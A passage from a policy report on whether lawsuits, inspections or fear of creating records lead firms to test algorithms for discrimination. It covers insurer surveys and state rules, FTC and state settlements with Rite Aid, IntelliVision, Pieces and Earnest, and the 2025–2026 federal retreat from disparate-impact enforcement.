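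The plaintiffs then had to find out what software State Farm used. In February 2024 a magistrate judge wrote that neither they nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure." He told the parties to identify the tools first and left the statistics on claims for a later phase. The plaintiffs also subpoenaed seven outside companies, including Salesforce and the data firm Verisk, but the court put the subpoenas on hold. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel the company to hand over more evidence. As of February 2026, the Clearinghouse still listed discovery as ongoing.

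The remark is weak evidence that State Farm did not routinely test its claims software for racial disparities, because a company that did would have a list of that software. But State Farm's lawyers may not have asked the right department before the hearing.

The case shows other insurers that a disparate-impact suit over an algorithm can survive a motion to dismiss. But more than three years after the plaintiffs sued, no court had ruled on whether State Farm's software disadvantages anyone. An insurer deciding whether to pay for a test would probably expect legal fees from such a suit, but not a large judgment soon.

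### What insurers say they test

The participant in the lending interviews who had seen no regular bias testing at insurers told Black and colleagues, "They have to be required to do it." One would expect little testing given insurers' weak legal exposure, but this is one person's impression, from a study of lending.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, has asked many more companies. Its members surveyed car insurers in 2022, home and life insurers in 2023, and health insurers in a survey that closed in January 2025. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reports that 88 percent of the car insurers, 70 percent of the home insurers, 58 percent of the life insurers and 92 percent of the health insurers were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. These figures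 are not strictly comparable, because generalized linear models, a standard tool for setting insurance prices, counted as AI in the life and health surveys but not in the car and home surveys.

Only the health survey concentrated on testing. Ninety-three companies took part, most of them large, and 84 answered the questions about testing and governance. Most of the other nine presumably had no use for the questions, since seven companies had no plans to use AI. These are the main answers, from DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*:

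| The company says it | Companies, of 84 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI principles modelled on the NAIC's | 77 | 92% |
| Documents the accuracy of its models' results | 69 | 82% |
| Tests its models' results for bias | 63 | 75% |
| Tests the data used for modelling for bias | 59 | 70% |
| Audits its models | 59 | 70% |
| Documents unfair discrimination | 53 | 63% |
| Estimates protected characteristics statistically | 32 | 38% |

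At least 14 companies therefore had principles but did not test their models' results for bias. Adopting principles takes little effort, and regulators had published a set for insurers to copy. Insurers also have commercial reasons to care about accuracy, so one would expect them to document it more often than unfair discrimination, as they did.

Sixty-three companies is still a large number, if they all mean the same thing by testing. Some clearly run the kind of test that lenders do. They compare error rates or outcomes by race, sex and age, and where they don't know a member's race they estimate it, most often with a version of the lenders' method that also uses first names. One company looks for members' race in clinical and administrative records, then in information about family members, and uses estimates only for the remaining members. It accepts an estimate only if the probability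 is at least 90 percent. Some health insurers already know the race of many of their members, which may explain how a company can test for racial bias without being among the 32 that estimate protected characteristics.

Other companies described much weaker measures. Asked how it tests results for bias, one said it keeps a human involved and provides links to the information behind each response. Another described its governance board at length but didn't describe a test. A third said it was still building its tests, and several said only that they followed an industry-standard approach.

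Some health insurers clearly test their models before deployment, but the share is unknown because the survey did not count how many do so or how often companies test. A few companies volunteered details. One said that its governance process requires a bias evaluation before a model is approved for deployment. Another tests models when it creates them, when it changes them significantly and at regular intervals. Others audit as needed, or had done an initial audit and planned to add periodic ones in 2025.

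Vendors complicate testing in insurance too. Companies said they had developed only 10 percent of their models entirely in-house. One company tests its own applications for bias but said most of its answers concerned models that other companies had built and managed. Another was only starting to work out which vendor products it needed to audit and whether it could audit them. Eleven companies had vendor contracts that could limit what they disclosed to regulators.

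Companies had a reason to describe their testing generously, because all of these answers went to regulators. The states collected the answers under their authority to examine insurers, and a compliance officer might not want to tell a future examiner that the company tests nothing. An honest "no" should still have been fairly safe, because the states agreed not to use the answers to judge companies' compliance with the law. Several of the written answers are also identical or nearly so, probably because affiliated companies replied separately. If so, the 63 companies have fewer than 63 testing programmes.

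Even taken at face value, the 75 percent figure does not show that insurers test without legal pressure, because health insurers face more of it than other insurers. The Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under the Act required those programmes, including many health insurers, to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support decisions about patients' care. That part of the rule took effect in May 2025, a few months after the survey closed, but companies had been able to prepare for it since 2024.

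Health insurers also have a medical reason to test. One respondent said it runs "Obermeyer-style assessments," a reference to Ziad Obermeyer, who showed with colleagues in 2019 that a widely used algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were because it predicted their medical spending instead of their health. An insurer that repeats this mistake will send extra care to the wrong people. A car insurer has no equivalent reason to look at race, and the surveys don't show how many do.

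### Colorado's law

Colorado was the first state to order insurers to test for this. Its 2021 law covers data from outside the traditional insurance file, such as credit scores, shopping habits and education, and models that use it. Insurers may not use such data or models if the result is disproportionately bad for a protected group and the disparity is larger than the link to losses and costs can justify. If outside data produced the prices in the car insurance example, the $250 gap would probably be lawful because it reflects the difference in expected claims, but the $400 gap probably would not.

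The law left the details to the state's insurance regulator. Since November 2023, the regulator has required life insurers that use outside data to keep an inventory of their data and models and to document how they test for unfair discrimination, what they find and what they do about it. In October 2025, it extended this rule to car and health insurers. The rule does not specify a test or a maximum allowable disparity.

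A draft rule of September 2023 would have done both for life insurers. It would have required them to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses and compare approval rates and premiums for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those for white applicants, adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. An insurer that found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5 percent in the premium per $1,000 of cover, would have had to investigate which variables caused it.

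This threshold works quite differently from the four-fifths rule. Suppose a life insurer approves 90 percent of white applicants and 84 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio is

0.84 ÷ 0.90 = 0.93

which passes the four-fifths rule easily, but the gap of six points would trigger an investigation under the draft. That seems sensible for life insurance, where insurers approve most applicants and a ratio of approval rates will hardly ever fall below 0.8. The requirement of statistical significance would let small insurers off, though. With 2,000 white applicants and 200 Black ones, the six-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 Black applicants it easily could be, and the insurer could stop there.

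The draft test also used decisions that insurers had already made about real applicants, so it would have found a disparity only after the model had been in use for a while. The draft was still not a final rule when the regulator extended the documentation rule in October 2025. More than four years after Colorado passed its law, insurers had to describe their tests but could still choose their own methods and thresholds.

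Life insurers had to file a progress report in June 2024 and a compliance report every year since that December. These are narrative reports signed by an officer, so they are better evidence that a company has a testing procedure than that the procedure changed any model. There is no public count of the models that insurers tested, altered or withdrew because of the law.

Even so, the design avoids the worst problem with New York City's hiring law, under which nobody can tell whether an employer that discloses nothing is breaking the law. Colorado's regulator licenses every insurer in the state and so knows who should be filing. A life insurer that uses no outside data must have an officer attest to that. Insurers can still escape the testing requirement by giving up outside data, much as some employers gave up their screening tools. Whether customers would gain from that depends on whether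 the traditional data produces smaller disparities, and this law would not require the insurer to find out.

### New York's circular letter

In July 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services set out its expectations in a circular letter to insurers. Such a letter explains how the department interprets existing law and does not create new law. An insurer could dispute that interpretation, but the department also examines insurers and can ask to see their records.

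The letter closely follows the three steps of a disparate-impact case. An insurer should first check whether its use of AI or outside data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should establish whether the effect has a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even if it has one, the insurer should search for a less discriminatory alternative that would reasonably meet its business needs, document the search, and adopt any such alternative it finds. The letter suggests several measures, including impact ratios and standardized mean differences, but sets no threshold.

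It also tells insurers to test a system before using it, regularly afterwards, and whenever they materially change it. This schedule is closer to what an engineer would want than that of Colorado's draft or New York City's audits. But it covers only underwriting and pricing, so it would not apply to claims software of the kind alleged in *Huskey*.

New York has in effect told its insurers to search for less discriminatory models, as a cautious lender does, without giving customers a new right to sue. If insurers now do this in New York, the threat of lawsuits is unlikely to be the reason. The best evidence that the state's instruction is the reason would be a national insurer that tests the models it uses in New York but not similar models it uses elsewhere, though no such comparison is public.

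### The regulators' pilot

Other states have been working out how to examine insurers' AI. In the summer of 2025 an NAIC working group proposed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of standard questions that are optional for examiners. Trade groups for nearly every kind of insurer opposed the planned pilot in a joint letter that December. They objected that it would be voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, that it had no set duration, and that it might start before companies could comment on the final version (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). They also feared that regulators could penalize a company for what the pilot revealed.

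They asked the regulators to make participation voluntary and to use the answers only to improve the tool. This resembles the argument that firms avoid testing because the results could be used against them in lawsuits, except that here the firms were worried about regulators. The request is reasonable for a pilot, since companies will probably be more candid if they won't be penalised for their answers. But if ordinary examinations worked this way, companies would have much less reason to take them seriously. The 1970s reviews of federal contractors worked when they carried serious penalties, and stopped working soon after the penalties shrank.

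The pilot went ahead in 2026 in 12 states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Colorado. Some states used the questions in scheduled examinations, and others sent them out as a separate questionnaire. The questions cover topics including a system's purpose and training data. In August the working group renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to make clear it was not a certification or a rating, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). In September the NAIC widened the pilot to machine learning (Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*), and regulators planned to consider adopting a revised version of the tool at their autumn meeting.

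If the inspection theory is right, insurers in the pilot states should start testing more, and for whatever the examiners ask about. The health survey could serve as a rough baseline, because nine of the 12 pilot states also took part in it. Asking its questions again in a few years would show whether the 21 companies that did not test their models' results for bias had begun to. For car, home and life insurers, regulators would first have to ask how many test now.

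Connecticut, one of the pilot states, may not wait for that. In December 2026 it proposed requiring insurers to continually test the AI they use in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Unlike New York's letter, the proposal would cover claims software, which Huskey and Wynn have been trying to learn about from State Farm since 2022.

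## Consumer protection law: testing required by orders and by advertising claims

A firm that never tests its algorithm can also face legal action under consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. Only the FTC can sue under the federal ban, but some states, including California, let private parties sue under their own laws.

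A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A firm can therefore be liable for using a system without reasonable checks, even if the system harms every racial group equally. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. A firm needs evidence before it advertises its product as accurate or unbiased, so firms that want to make such claims have a reason to test.

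### Rite Aid's face recognition

The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The software compared customers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people and alerted staff when it found a match. For most people in the database, the alert included instructions to approach the customer, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

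The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy before deploying it. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, and Rite Aid did not ask whether the vendor had tested the product. It ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. When it changed vendors, it again did not ask for test results. It also never checked whether errors were more common for some races or for women. In one incident, staff called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair."

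Rite Aid might not have learned much from a vendor's accuracy figure anyway. Suppose the software confuses two different people once in a million comparisons. A store that compares each customer with 30,000 faces would still flag about 3 percent of innocent customers, or 30 in every 1,000. If two of every 1,000 customers really were in the database, about 30 of the 32 alerts would be wrong. A store can find out how many of its alerts are wrong only by testing the software with its own cameras and a database of realistic size.

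Rite Aid could have found many of the errors by checking its own records. In about eight months, the software produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the database. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days.

An internal presentation argued for expanding the programme after the pilot. The only risk it listed was "media attention and customer acceptance," not lawsuits. The FTC presumably chose the most damaging document it had, but this one is unusually direct evidence of what a company worried about before anybody sued.

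Rite Aid settled when the FTC sued in December 2023, but said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about face recognition. It described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores, while the FTC put the number in the hundreds. Rite Aid also said it had stopped using the technology before the FTC's investigation began, as Alder reports in The HIPAA Journal. Reuters had published an investigation of the programme in 2020, the year it ended, so publicity may have done more than the law to end it.

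The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. After that, the company would have had to assess the risks in writing and test any new system before deployment and at least once a year (Zweifel-Keegan, *Biased AI systems face the music*). The assessment had to cover differences in accuracy between groups. The yearly tests had to be run under conditions close to those of actual use, and Rite Aid had to shut the system down if it could not control the risks (DLA Piper, 2024).

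Rite Aid had closed all its stores by October 2025 (Washington Examiner, *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide*, 2025). The ban still had more than three years to run, so the order stopped one company from using face recognition but never led to the test it described.

The case may also not have frightened other companies much. Rite Aid paid no fine (Mayer Brown, *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use*, 2023), and the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first unfair practice. Rite Aid did have to delete its images and any algorithms built from them, and a five-year ban is expensive for a company that relies on the technology. A retailer that overlooked these penalties might conclude that it risks only being ordered to test.

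Rite Aid's history also gives reason to doubt that firms will comply with orders. The company had been under an FTC data security order since 2010, and the FTC alleged that it violated that order, for example by assessing many vendors orally and keeping no records.

Zweifel-Keegan notes that FTC orders bind only the company concerned but thinks other companies will treat them as guidance. He advises retailers to study this one. Mayer Brown advised companies to consider reviewing their biometric practices and vendor contracts. Both wrote soon after the settlement, too early to know whether anybody would take the advice. A retailer that took the case seriously might have stopped using face recognition instead of testing it, as some employers did with hiring tools.

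### Evidence before the claim

The rule on advertising is stricter about timing. Under a policy that the FTC (1984) still cites, a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. A company that tests the claim only after publishing it has broken the law, even if the claim turns out to be true. How much evidence the company needs depends on several factors, including the cost of getting it and the consequences if the claim is false.

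In practice the rule is a little less strict, because the FTC says that suing is often inappropriate once later evidence proves the claim true. A company that is confident in its product may therefore advertise a claim before testing it. The rule also requires evidence only by the time the claim is advertised, so a company could sell an untested product for a year before advertising an accuracy figure.

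IntelliVision, a California company, sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. It promised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website and told business customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had no testing to support either claim.

But IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms for testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's published results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and that on one measure the algorithms were not among the best 100. So a company can have its product tested, get a bad result and still advertise the opposite. The public results also made the company's claims much easier to challenge, because an outsider would have had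 trouble knowing that the claims were false if the only tests had been internal and privileged, like Workday's.

The settlement, which the FTC made final in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing." It lasts 20 years and requires the company to keep records of its tests, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $51,744, the FTC said when it announced the case.

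A claim of "zero bias" is particularly hard to support. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to say what "bias" means, but argued that a company that uses the word without defining it must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation. One of these, he said, is that the software makes each kind of error equally often for every race and sex.

For a hiring tool, this could be impossible. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants would do a job well, and a perfect model advances exactly those 90 people. It makes no errors for either sex, so it is unbiased in the sense of Ferguson's example. But the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so a customer who understood "unbiased" to mean equal selection rates would be misled. Equalizing those rates would mean rejecting suitable men or advancing unsuitable women, and the error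 rates would then differ. A careful vendor would have to make a narrower claim, such as one about the specific measure it had tested.

Precise advertising claims can also lead to legal trouble. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes for hospitals. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading output. The Texas attorney general called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and settled with it in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures and said the settlement was not financial, according to Healthcare Dive.

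A figure that low takes a great deal of testing to support. If the true rate were exactly one severe error per 100,000 notes, the chance of finding none in 300,000 notes would be

(1 − 0.00001)^300,000 = 0.05

So a company would have to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below the advertised one. At two minutes per note, that would take 10,000 hours. Checking 3,000 notes and finding no severe errors would take only 100 hours, but it would support only a claim of less than one in 1,000, which is much less impressive in an advertisement. This calculation does not show how Pieces arrived at its own figure, and the settlement did not decide whether that figure was right.

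The Texas settlement binds only Pieces, which must make clear disclosures. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), in *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI*, suggest that other businesses use its terms as questions when they vet AI products. If hospitals did this, vendors would have to test their products to answer, and the case would have influenced companies that Texas never investigated. But this is a law firm's suggestion, not evidence of what hospitals or vendors did.

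### Earnest and the untested lending model

Massachusetts reached a settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, in July 2025. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had never tested its lending models for disparate impact. Until 2017, one of the models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. Earnest denied breaking any law.

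The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settlement with Earnest, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, treats the failure to test as part of an unfair or deceptive practice in its own right. Earnest's compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy, but according to the state, the officer never received one.

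Neither the lawsuit explanation nor the inspection explanation fits Earnest well. Borrowers could have sued it for discrimination, and the CFPB had authority to examine private student lenders. If the allegation is true, neither was enough to make Earnest test its algorithm. But the CFPB chooses which non-bank lenders to examine largely by risk, rather than examining them all on a fixed schedule, so Earnest may have had much less contact with examiners than a large bank.

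The company paid $2.5 million. A $200,000 test, as in the earlier examples, would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a settlement by eight percentage points. This calculation probably overstates the test's value, because the payment also covered other allegations, including that the company automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card.

Earnest must now test its models for discrimination every year and keep an inventory of the models and their test results. It must also choose events that trigger extra tests, and these events "may include" creating or updating a model. The terms do not clearly require a new model to pass a test before Earnest uses it. The company can no longer use a college's default rate or rank, regardless of test results.

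It must also report to the attorney general after an initial review and then annually for three years, and the state can ask for the underlying data. This inspection arose from an enforcement case, much like the court-ordered hiring plans that worked best in the older employment studies.

The Massachusetts attorney general said the case against Earnest would "put lenders on notice" (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). This claim has more support than it did for Rite Aid, because a fair lending team told Black and colleagues that it used other lenders' settlements to win internal arguments. The Earnest settlement could lead another lender to test in the same way, although the interviews were about earlier cases. Many other lenders were already testing, so the settlement could matter most to online lenders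 that examiners seldom visit.

### Avoiding the claim

Deception law may not lead a company to test its product, because the company can comply by making no claims about it. Under the FTC's 1984 policy, advertisers do not have to support claims they did not make. IntelliVision could satisfy its order by removing a few sentences from its website and never testing again. If advertising a product as unbiased would bring in $150,000 of extra profit and the test would cost $200,000, it would make more sense to drop the claim.

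Customers could prevent this by refusing to buy products without evidence. Most of the hiring vendors in the 2019 review mentioned bias on their websites, presumably because employers cared about it. But Rite Aid bought face recognition software from a vendor that expressly refused to vouch for its accuracy. The people the software misidentified were not the vendor's customers and had no say in the purchase.

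A company can face an unfairness case even if it makes no claims about its algorithm. Rite Aid told its staff not to reveal that it used face recognition, so it was unlikely to have misled shoppers with claims about accuracy, but the FTC sued over the missing tests. Massachusetts took a broad view of what counts as a claim, arguing that because Earnest advertised its lending technology, borrowers reasonably expected it to have adequate procedures for avoiding discrimination. By that argument, a lender could need a testing programme even if its advertisements never used the word "fair". Earnest settled, so no court ruled on the argument in its case.

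### Federal enforcement in 2026

The federal government has become much less likely to bring a case about unequal outcomes. President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability in April 2025, and the CFPB removed disparate impact from its lending rule in 2026. But Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as a sign that states would continue to use the theory.

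An unfairness case does not need that theory. The FTC could have sued Rite Aid without mentioning race, for failing to check the software's accuracy. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Another case like Rite Aid's therefore seems unlikely under the current administration, although neither the plan nor the executive order could repeal the ban on unfair practices.

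Deception cases have more bipartisan support. The FTC had only Democratic members when it approved the Rite Aid settlement, but both Republicans voted for the IntelliVision case, including Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman in January 2025. In August 2025, the FTC completed a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate without adequate evidence. A company that publishes an unsupported accuracy figure therefore faces a greater risk of FTC action than one that uses an untested system without making claims about it. State attorneys general could still act against either company, and both a Republican in Texas and a Democrat in Massachusetts have brought such cases.

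## Does testing fall when enforcement is withdrawn?

Like the FTC, the federal agencies that enforce discrimination law in lending, employment and housing have pulled back since 2025. They have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact, though private plaintiffs and the states can still sue over it. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on why firms test, because the same firms face much less public enforcement than they did two years ago. But the experiment is messy because the agencies acted at different times, one of their changes also weakens private suits, and several states were adding rules of their own.

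### What the agencies changed

Before the White House acted, and without any change in the law, the CFPB wrote in a memo that it would no longer conduct bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence". Black and colleagues say this essentially ended its review of disparate impact. A scoring model offers little other evidence of bias, since it has no motives and usually doesn't use race as an input.

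On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). The order could not repeal a statute or stop a private suit.

| Date | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | CFPB ends bias examinations based only on statistics; president issues the executive order | All the statutes; private and state suits |
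| September 2025 | EEOC tells staff to close charges that allege only disparate impact | Workers' own suits under Title VII |
| December 2025 | Justice Department drops disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money | Claims of intentional discrimination |
| January 2026 | HUD proposes to delete its disparate-impact rule | Private suits under the Fair Housing Act |
| July 2026 | CFPB's removal of disparate impact from Regulation B takes effect | Fair Housing Act suits over mortgages; state law; federal credit claims if courts accept them |

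The EEOC's memo told staff to close disparate impact charges by September 30, with limited exceptions, and to send workers "right to sue" letters by October 31, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). A worker then has 90 days to sue, so anyone whose letter arrived on October 31 had until January 29, 2026. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the EEOC can't remove it, but these workers lost an investigator who could demand the employer's records before anyone had paid a lawyer. The employment law firm Seyfarth reports in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the EEOC has also cut many of its statisticians and labour economists and withdrawn its 2022 guidance on AI and disability.

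In housing, HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete the rule that sets out the three-step test, saying that courts, not an agency, should interpret disparate-impact liability (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*). In August HUD still described this as a proposal. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims stands whether or not the rule is deleted. HUD had already revoked earlier guidance and said it would prioritize intentional discrimination (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

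### Whether borrowers can still sue

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, like the one in *Griggs*. The new version states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act provides no such test. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race.

In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB reasons from the wording of the credit statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB finds no reference to effects in that phrase. The Supreme Court has looked for words about the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable", before reading disparate impact into a statute. The old rule relied on committee reports from the 1970s, which the CFPB thinks cannot make up for the missing words.

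Critics of the rule reasonably reply that in 2015 the Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgages, even though that part has no such words either. The CFPB answers that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would be pointless unless Congress expected disparate-impact claims, and that the credit statute has no similar exemption. NCLC argues that the Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed the credit statute.

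By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have found, with little discussion, that the statute covers disparate impact, and two have only assumed it. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the decisions that found coverage, on other grounds, and has never decided the question itself. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently read the statute to cover disparate impact, which is a little too strong for the appeals courts. A borrower can still bring the claim, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But her lawyer now has to prove that the statute covers disparate impact, which most lenders used to concede.

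The Act also protects a creditor that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender sued over a personal loan it refused in late 2026 could argue that this protection applies. But borrowers have five years to sue under the Act, so a cautious lender has to consider how judges and regulators will see today's model in 2031.

The rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued to overturn it in May 2026, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC suggests that the first case could weaken the rule's effect while lenders wait for a decision. If so, lenders that keep testing through 2026 may be doing so only because the case is undecided.

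### What each answer predicts

Because the rule weakened private suits too, the best period to study is the 15 months before it took effect, from April 2025 to July 2026. During those months, the CFPB no longer looked for disparate impact in statistics, but Regulation B still recognized it and borrowers could sue as before. Lenders should have kept testing if they test mainly because of private suits, and begun testing less if they test mainly because of examinations.

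After July 2026, researchers can also compare different types of loans at the same lender. Mortgage applicants can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, but the federal claim for car loans, credit cards and personal loans has become doubtful. If the threat of lawsuits drives testing, a lender might now test its personal loan models less but should keep testing its mortgage models. If inspections drive testing, it should decline for both, since examiners have lost interest in both. The difference may be small, because arbitration clauses already kept many personal loan customers from suing as a group.

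Employers already faced few inspections and few EEOC suits, so neither view predicts a large fall in their testing. If their testing held steady, that would be little evidence for one view over the other.

The third answer, that firms avoid creating records, is harder to turn into a prediction. It might seem that testing becomes safer when fewer people can use a bad result against the firm. But they also give the firm its reason to test. In the earlier example, testing saved a firm $300,000 in expected losses, and the risk of a bad result on file cost it $150,000, so a $200,000 test was not worth buying. If every kind of suit became half as likely, the net benefit would be

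0.5 × ($300,000 − $150,000) = $75,000

and the firm would be even less willing to test.

Withdrawing enforcement makes testing more attractive only if it reduces the danger of testing by more than it reduces the benefit. That could happen at a lender whose lawyers can keep a test result from plaintiffs but not from examiners. Suppose that without the examiners, the danger falls to $50,000 and the benefit only to $270,000. The net benefit is then $220,000, and the lender buys the test.

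The withdrawal also creates a danger that hardly existed before, which is that records of a lender's search for a less discriminatory model could be treated as evidence of intentional discrimination. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was now looking for direct evidence of such discrimination. In its new rule, the CFPB expresses concern that fear of disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race. Fair lending examiners used to hope to find memos explaining that a lender chose a model because it approved more Black applicants. A lender's lawyer might now worry that such a memo looks like evidence of disparate treatment. If fear of creating these records affects what lenders do, they will probably give up searching for less discriminatory alternatives before they give up measuring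 disparities.

### Forecasts and requests, but few observations

The CFPB expects its rule to reduce testing at least somewhat. In its cost-benefit analysis, it says lenders may save what they now spend on "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate impact, and on evaluating alternatives. It adds that no lender has to change anything, and that the Fair Housing Act and state laws will limit the savings. One consumer group objected that the CFPB could not claim both large savings and little change in lenders' behaviour. The CFPB replied that lenders would save on examinations in any case, but might not save on the rest if other laws kept them testing.

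The CFPB made this forecast in defense of its own rule. It wrote that it knew of no data that would allow a reliable estimate of the savings, although it had supervised lenders for almost 15 years. Still, the agency, which opposes disparate-impact liability, and researchers who support such liability agree that lenders do at least some of this testing because of regulation.

Lenders' requests during the rulemaking, however, suggest that testing may continue. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that creditors could keep using statistical estimates of applicants' race to check their compliance. One industry commenter said creditors would still have to consider the effects of neutral policies because other federal and state laws require it. Another cited business reasons, such as finding underserved customers. The CFPB declined to add the clarification, saying that such guidance would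 be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws.

The requests suggest that part of the industry wanted to keep testing after examiners stopped asking for it. They may well have been sincere, but a trade group loses nothing by asking for permission its members may never use.

The requests also show that some lenders worried testing itself might get them into trouble, which fits the third answer better than the other two.

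Lawyers' advice, such as the warning in Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, is weaker evidence still.

None of these documents measures whether a lender tested less in 2026 than in 2024. The lending interviews predate the CFPB's rule, so they can serve only as a baseline. Until someone collects comparable evidence from a later period, the withdrawal of enforcement does not support any of the three answers over the others.

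Even good data from 2026 might come too early to show the effect of withdrawing enforcement. A lender may have a vendor contract that runs for another year, and its compliance staff will not all leave at once. The contractor reviews of the 1970s still had effects in the 1990s. Inspections could therefore be the reason lenders test, even if testing continues two years after examiners lose interest. But if lenders stopped within months, that would be strong evidence against the view that the threat of lawsuits makes them test.

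### State rules that blur the comparison

Some states have instead tightened their rules. Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have made evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an applicant sues over an automated hiring tool. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, intended or not. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, covering employment, housing and lending.

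An employer that tested more in 2026 might therefore have been responding to California rather than ignoring the federal government. Of these states, California has also come closest to writing the lawsuit theory into law, because under its rule an employer can cite good testing in its defence and has to explain a failure to test.

American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules for lenders. NCLC adds that New York's financial regulator wrote to remind creditors that a disparate impact may violate state law. A national lender that uses one model everywhere may test it because of a single state's strict rules. The model it uses in Texas would then still be tested, even though nothing in Texas prompted the testing.

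The date a state law takes effect is also a poor guide to when firms respond. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI that was due to take effect in February 2026, but in 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. A company could have started testing early to prepare for the law, or stopped when it was postponed. Connecticut's December 2026 proposal on insurers' use of AI could also lead insurers to start testing before it becomes binding, if it ever does.

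State rules make it easier to compare lenders that face state examinations with lenders that mostly don't. New York's regulator can examine the lenders it licenses, and its examiners may ask about disparate impact. Federal law largely bars states from examining national banks, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a state attorney general can sue them to enforce state law. New York borrowers and the state's attorney general can sue both kinds of lender. If examinations drive testing, testing should have fallen more at the national banks. The comparison would have to allow for size, because national banks tend to be larger and have more settled routines.

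### Data that would settle it

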